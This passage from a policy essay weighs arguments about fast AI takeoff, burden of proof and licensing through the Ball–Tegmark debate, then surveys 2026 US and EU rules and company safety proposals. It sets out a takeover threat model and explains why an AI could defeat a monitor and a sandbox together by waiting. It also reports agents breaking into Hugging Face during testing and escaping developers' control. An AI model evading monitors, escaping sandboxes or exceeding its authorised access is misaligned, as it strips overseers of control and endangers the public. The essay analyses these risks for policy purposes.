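3. If it doesn't, it quickly finds out what it needs to know.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something that can do enormous damage.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

One way to assess a list like this is to multiply the probabilities of its conditions, as Marcus did with the steps of *AI 2027*. If each of the six conditions has a 50 per cent chance, the product is under 2 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 53 per cent. A sceptic can use the lower figure to make the scenario look absurd, but the higher one should worry people who find every step convincing, because it means that six steps that each seem nearly certain are only slightly more likely than not to all happen.

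Neither sum fits Luuk's conditions. The system needs either the second or the third, so multiplying both counts against the scenario twice. He also treats the fifth as following automatically from the ones before it. And somebody who wants to know what would happen after a superintelligence appeared should take the first as given. The next table makes these corrections one at a time. (The probabilities are invented, and Luuk doesn't estimate any.)

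| How to do the sum | Each condition at 50% | Each condition at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all six | 1.6% | 53% |
| Require only one of the two knowledge conditions | 4.7% | 65% |
| Also treat the fifth condition as certain | 9.4% | 72% |
| Also assume that the superintelligence exists | 19% | 80% |

At 50 per cent, the answer is twelve times as large, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The result depends on how somebody divided up the story and which question they meant to answer.

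Even the last row is right only if each figure is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. People find this hard to keep in mind. Somebody might reasonably put the chance that an AI could gain control of a power grid within two weeks at one in ten. But at this step in the chain, the AI is a superintelligence that already knows everything it needs to know, so the probability should be higher. If people use the unconditional figure at every step, the product will be far too small.

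Chains can also make a scenario look too likely, because they include only the obstacles their author thought of. Luuk assumes that once the system has gained control, it stays in control long enough to act. If we make this a seventh condition, also at 90 per cent, the simple product falls from 53 to 48 per cent. Adding any other forgotten obstacle would lower it further.

The product is still only the probability of one route to catastrophe. Luuk says his conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe but not necessary, since a disaster could also happen by accident or over several years.

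### A brake with numbers in it

Luuk also describes what would slow a takeoff precisely enough for other people to check, which sceptics of a fast takeoff don't often do. He argues that a superintelligence would still have to test its ideas, and that tests in the physical world can't be rushed. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

In his simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of all the ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is:

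β + (1 − β) × *r*

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If one idea in a hundred works, the ordinary agent succeeds in about 11 per cent of its tests and the superintelligent agent in about 90 per cent, so the superintelligent agent is roughly eight times as fast. If half the ideas work, the figures are 55 and 95 per cent, and the superintelligent agent is less than twice as fast. Its advantage never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare good ideas become.

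The length of each test matters more than the choice of ideas. When Luuk made tests a hundred times slower, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Requiring permission for the most important steps also reduced the superintelligence's advantage, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the simulated digital world, because an agent that wastes no time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting for approval.

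This is a real mechanism with quantities in it, but Luuk chose the quantities rather than measuring them. An ordinary agent picks the best idea one time in ten, so even an agent that always picked it would be only ten times as fast, and no intelligence in that comparison could exceed this limit. If ordinary agents picked the best idea one time in a hundred, the limit would be a hundred times as fast. The agents also can't invent a quicker test, which is one of the first things a clever researcher with a slow experiment would try. Luuk acknowledges that his simulation leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and races between competitors.

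However, he accepts that a system could learn and gain control very quickly where tests run on computers and nobody has to approve the crucial steps. AI research and computer break-ins can both meet these conditions, so the delays he describes would slow a new drug or weapon much more than the events in the early chapters of *AI 2027*.

### What people leave unsaid

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, provide some evidence of how people use mechanisms when they argue about AI. They analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They also filled in premises that the arguments needed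 but the guests had left unstated.

Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about the risk of extinction. They paired conclusions from opposite sides, including those of guests who had never met, and looked for the points where the reasoning first diverged. About 40 per cent of these points were claims about causes and 26 per cent were forecasts. Only 19 per cent concerned current facts, though such facts made up nearly 39 per cent of the premises. Differences over values accounted for 11 per cent. So the two sides mostly accept the same facts and want the same outcome, but disagree about cause and effect.

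When the guests discussed AI's risks, they left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with about 9 per cent of their factual claims. They said what they thought was true but often didn't explain how it led to their conclusion. The two sides disagree most about causes, so they often leave out what the other side wants explained.

Koçak and colleagues took 21 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments about how quickly AI could become powerful enough to be decisive, and grouped them by mechanism. Ten of the optimistic arguments were that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Only three relied on physical limits or bottlenecks that would prevent a fast takeoff, and two more on developers adding safeguards as they went. Ten of the pessimistic arguments relied on AI improving itself and escaping control. Another 20 were versions of the claim that technology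 was moving faster than human wisdom or safety work. That may well be true, but it can't support a forecast until someone has measured both speeds.

The models listed seven points of disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Four of them followed from the two men's different forecasts of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

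This evidence covers only the guests of one podcast, as language models summarised them. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which supports the accuracy of the summaries but doesn't show that the guests represent other people. Koçak and colleagues also filed disagreements about what counts as good enough evidence under values, so we can't tell from their results how often people are really arguing about the burden of proof. They suggest that the distinction deserves its own study.

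### Slow catastrophes need a mechanism too

Towards the end of the debate, Ball described a future he called very likely, a "rentier state" that lives on income from something it controls instead of depending on its people's work. A small group runs the state, a middle class lives on legal privileges, and a large underclass has very little say in anything. He gave a rough path to it, in which AI undermines the nation state and badly designed regulation helps the wrong people take control, but he didn't offer a model. By the standard he applied to extinction, he hasn't shown mechanically how this would happen either.

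*Why do we need social singularity?* pointed out in August 2026 that people who expect gradual disempowerment also have to explain how it would happen. A slow scenario still consists of causal steps, each of which can fail, though it can seem more sober than a sudden one because nothing in it is spectacular.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes is enough to show that gradual disempowerment is possible. To show that it is likely, someone would have to estimate how far wages must fall as a share of the economy before governments stop listening to voters, and how much time voters would have to react. To show that it is permanent, they would also have to explain why people couldn't regain their influence.

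Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. Their governments can raise a lot of money without taxing workers much, and in several of them ordinary people have little political power. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests the order of events matters, and strong institutions may survive a change in how the government is funded. Norway is weaker evidence about AI, since its government still needs people to staff its hospitals, police and army.

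People who predict a slow scenario have less excuse for lacking measurements. If superintelligence could arrive within weeks, people may have to act on a rough model because they can't wait for data. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and governments already publish figures on wages and tax revenue. Researchers could compare countries where workers' share of income was falling quickly with countries where it was stable, and check whether governments in the first group became less likely to adopt policies that most voters supported. If wages fell from 60 to 40 per cent of income in one country and its government remained just as responsive to voters, Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain why their mechanism had failed there. People who trust voters to correct the problem would have to explain how voters still could if the government had become much less responsive.

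## Who has to show safety before such a system is built

Researchers can leave questions like these open until they have more evidence, but a government can't. Letting companies go on building more powerful AI while people argue about the danger is a decision, and so is stopping them. The burden of proof in policy therefore determines what happens while nobody knows the answer, whereas in an argument it determines what people should believe.

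Courts also have to decide cases without waiting for better evidence, so the law says in advance who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof also depends on which mistake would be worse. A civil claim only has to be more likely true than false, but a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, because most people think it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. For the same reason, someone can think superintelligence will probably be safe and still want companies to prove it first. People who think it quite dangerous may also oppose that rule, because they expect the regulator to make things worse.

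### Rules that follow experience

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Dean Ball described how the United States usually regulates a new technology. People build and use it, and some who get hurt sue. Court cases and everyday practice lead to standards that most of the industry accepts, and the government eventually turns some of these into law. Ball thinks that standards written without such experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. He expects standards for general AI models to develop over a decade or more. When Max Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence had arrived, Ball said it might.

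Tegmark agreed that this approach had worked for cars. They killed many people before governments required seat belts, but each crash left nearly all of society alive to learn from it. He thinks the approach fails for technologies so powerful that even one mistake would be unacceptable, such as hydrogen bombs, which people are not allowed to buy even if victims could sue afterwards.

Ball accepts much of this. He said that if a pandemic made with a company's AI did $100 trillion of damage, lawsuits would bankrupt the company and still leave its victims largely uncompensated. In an interview with Wiblin two months earlier, he said unlikely catastrophes are probably the risks government is best placed to handle. So the two men disagree mainly about whether superintelligence is more like a car or a bomb, and the answer depends partly on how it arrives.

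Suppose a new kind of AI failure injures people for the first time, and the regulator needs three years to understand it and write a rule. If systems capable of a fatal mistake arrive ten years after those first injuries, the rule will already have been in force for seven years. If they arrive after six months, there will be no rule yet, even if the regulator does its job perfectly.

Gradual progress therefore supports Ball's approach, as long as people can recover from early mistakes. It supports the approach less when the danger is the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people may not notice any single moment when things go wrong.

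### From a ban to a licence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably. The prohibition would therefore stay in place while scientists were divided. Tegmark said people signed for different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity.

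Ball objected that a law has to define what it bans. A system that had largely solved mathematics and was a better lawyer than anyone alive might well count as superintelligent, and he would want people to have it. He also thinks nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that research, which would give the group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

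Tegmark replied that the law needn't mention superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept, such as overthrowing the government or helping terrorists make biological weapons. Companies would have to convince independent experts that their systems wouldn't cause these harms, much as drug companies do with clinical trials.

This avoids the problem of definition, but it is a different proposal from the Statement. A licensing body could approve a system that met its standards even if many scientists and most of the public opposed it, whereas the Statement gives both groups something close to a veto. Ball noticed the change and remarked at the end that Tegmark hadn't spent much time defending the Statement itself. Tegmark said the Statement was deliberately vague. He wanted to establish that most people favour some restriction and leave the details to experts in drafting laws.

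### Proving that something won't happen

Ball objected to licensing mainly because regulators don't generally ask anyone to prove a negative. The American aviation authority requires a manufacturer to show positive claims about a plane's parts, for instance that the metal in a turbine blade meets a particular standard, rather than prove that the plane will never crash. Ball couldn't see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything.

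Tegmark offered nuclear reactors as a model. As he described the rule, a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. The regulator sets this limit but lets the company choose how to meet it.

Suppose, for example, that a reactor melts down only if its main and backup pumps fail in the same year. If each pump has a one in 100 chance of failing that year, and the failures are independent, the risk of a meltdown is one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate the one in 100 figure because people have run pumps for decades and counted the failures.

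An AI company might likewise have a monitor that misses one dangerous action in 100 and a sandbox, or sealed-off computing environment, that lets through one escape attempt in 100. It can't multiply the two figures to get a one in 10,000 chance that both fail, because a system clever enough to fool the monitor is also more likely to be able to escape the sandbox. Unlike a pump, the system could also wait until it was able to do both.

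So Ball is right that nobody could honestly give Tegmark's regulator a number like this for a superintelligence, but that doesn't show the risk is small. Most of their disagreement about policy is over what should happen when a company can't calculate the risk. Tegmark would deny it a licence, while Ball would let it release the system and answer for any harm in court.

Some safety demands are much easier to check than others. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), in September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted GPT-6 Astra withdrawn if OpenAI couldn't guarantee its safety. That is close to asking OpenAI to prove a negative. Representative Ted Lieu asked Dario Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. An inspector could test whether Anthropic can do so now by ordering a shutdown without warning and looking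 for copies still running.

Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known. Events since then have supported both of them a little. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face during a test, and a promise not to release dangerous models doesn't protect against harm done during testing.

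### Who would control the regulator

Ball expects that a licensing body would soon judge models on much more than their risk of catastrophe. He said he wouldn't worry about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he thinks all nine justices would say no. But a panel that included unions and other interested groups might block a useful model to protect jobs.

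Ball thinks the FDA, America's drug regulator, shows how licensing can lock in old assumptions. The agency developed when scientists thought a disease was much the same in everyone, so it relies on large trials that measure average results. These trials work poorly for treatments designed for a single patient, and the people who run them have an interest in keeping them. He also fears that licensing would help a small group take control of the state.

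Tegmark agreed that the risk of capture was real. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that before launch companies make a good quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the American government. A narrow remit would leave other interests less to exploit, though a later Congress could widen it. He also pointed out that Ball wants to reform the FDA rather than close it. If a flawed regulator is better than none for medicines, Ball has to explain why AI is different. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like the computer, which did well without a licensing body.

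During the debate, Ball said that every top-down regulatory system carries a high burden of proof, whereas Tegmark puts the burden on whoever wants to build superintelligence. Both worry about decisions that can't be reversed. Ball told Wiblin that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what comes later, so rules aimed at the wrong problem could help bring about the future he wants to avoid. This is a serious concern, but unlike a bad law, which Congress can repeal, a superintelligence may be impossible to recall.

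Ball does change his mind when the evidence changes. He opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 because the new reasoning models had impressed him. Someone who wants rules to follow experience should behave this way, but the approach works only if the evidence comes before the damage.

### What a year's delay is worth

Nobody can rule out superintelligence within ten years or be sure that people would survive it. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of building something that might kill everyone, society should take precautions. This argument for precaution is hard to reject, but it leaves open which precautions to take and how much they are worth.

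Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay superintelligence by a year. The following figures are invented.

- A catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive.
- A year of extra safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.
- The delay would cost 5 million lives, because medical discoveries would come a year later. (That is about one in twelve of the deaths in a normal year.)

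If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without a delay, the expected number of lives saved by delaying is:

*p* × 0.1 × 8 billion = *p* × 800 million

This is more than 5 million if *p* is above about 0.6 per cent. An unlikely danger can therefore justify a delay that leads to millions of deaths.

But delay may also have risks. Suppose it creates a 5 per cent chance that a careless rival builds superintelligence first, and that the rival's system is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. The table shows the expected lives saved with and without this risk, for comparison with the 5 million lost. The top and bottom rows use the probabilities Ball and Tegmark gave in the debate, on the assumption that loss of control would kill everyone.

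| Chance of catastrophe without delay | Lives saved if no rival gets ahead | Lives saved with a 5% chance of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ball) | 80,000 | 36,000 |
| 1% | 8 million | 3.6 million |
| 90% (Tegmark) | 720 million | 644 million |

At 1 per cent, the rival reverses the answer. The delay was worth having, and now it costs more lives than it saves. If the chance of a careless rival rose above about 9 per cent, delaying would actually make a catastrophe more likely. For someone who starts at 90 per cent, the rival's chance would have to be about 47 per cent before that happened, because a careless rival can hardly make things worse. (The table treats the rival's system as certain to cause a catastrophe in that row, since a probability can't go above 100 per cent.)

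Ball and Tegmark disagree about the figure for rivals, among other things. Ball thinks America would lose a lot by slowing down while others carried on. Tegmark thinks the Chinese government likes control too much to let a company build something that could overthrow it. If Tegmark is right, the 5 per cent is too high. But the rival might also be another American company, which a national law could stop but a voluntary pause could not.

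People who reject the argument from a 1 per cent chance usually dispute one of the other inputs. Some say that an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that today's language models aren't a step towards superintelligence. Somebody who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million would expect a year's delay to save 80 people.

Others say that nobody can do useful safety research on a system that doesn't exist yet. If so, the one-tenth reduction becomes zero, and delay is a pure loss however great the danger. This objection was stronger before 2026, when researchers had few examples of AI agents escaping their developers' control. It may still be right about superintelligence, if the methods that work on today's agents fail on much more capable ones. Critics also point out that many people already work on AI risk. That matters less to a government, which can make rules, than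 to a donor choosing between causes.

The sum leaves out people who haven't been born. Anyone who counts them will accept delay at much lower probabilities of catastrophe. At Ball's 0.01 per cent, a year's delay would be worthwhile if a catastrophe meant the loss of more than 500 billion present and future lives. The sum also leaves out other changes during the delay. If companies kept buying chips for a year while the software did not improve, the next system would have more machines to run on, and its arrival could be more sudden.

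### Where the burden lies at the end of 2026

No US federal law requires a company to show that a superintelligence would be safe before building one. Congress hadn't passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the companies were still asking for one at the end of November. President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

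California does have binding rules. SB 53, the law Ball supported, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In September the governor signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, in The Business Times, describes them as a framework for independent evaluations and audits.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

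Even the European law doesn't require developers to get permission before training a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties in California and Europe, applies its risk assessments to models it has released. It covers models in internal use only where they might get round human oversight. That is a large gap if the most dangerous period comes before release, when a laboratory is using its best system to build the next one.

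Anthropic's proposals changed a good deal in the autumn, and in October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill that put the burden of proof on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that get out of their developers' control. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

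This might work if danger built up slowly and visibly. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, the risk might not look imminent until a few days before the disaster. Outside evaluators would have up to 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it, and the department would then have to prepare a court case.

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation that would move much of the burden of showing safety to developers. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors.

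In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 helps to build Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5, between March and November. A wait of 60 to 90 days at each step would add four to six months to a sequence that takes eight. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would add four weeks over the same two steps.

Amodei still opposes a complete halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence outright.

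OpenAI has moved towards using safety cases, a method from older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases, but it admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

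Safety cases partly answer Ball's question about what a developer could positively claim. A developer can claim, for example, that its sandbox has no route to the internet, and have other people try to find one. It can also claim that its monitor catches known kinds of misbehaviour. It can claim much less about kinds that nobody has seen yet, and a superintelligence would be the most likely source of those.

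OpenAI also judges its own safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. These checks are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for the company, whereas Tegmark wanted experts with no money at stake. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI said in November that it now requires a safety review before it uses a model internally or releases it.

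OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's principles, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards each time their models pass a new level of capability. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made people lose control of their future. In 2023, it wrote that the world couldn't "just be reactive" about such systems and suggested an international authority to inspect them. The new proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

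OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code that outsiders can't check, so a regulator would have to rely on the company to say whether a model had passed the first threshold.
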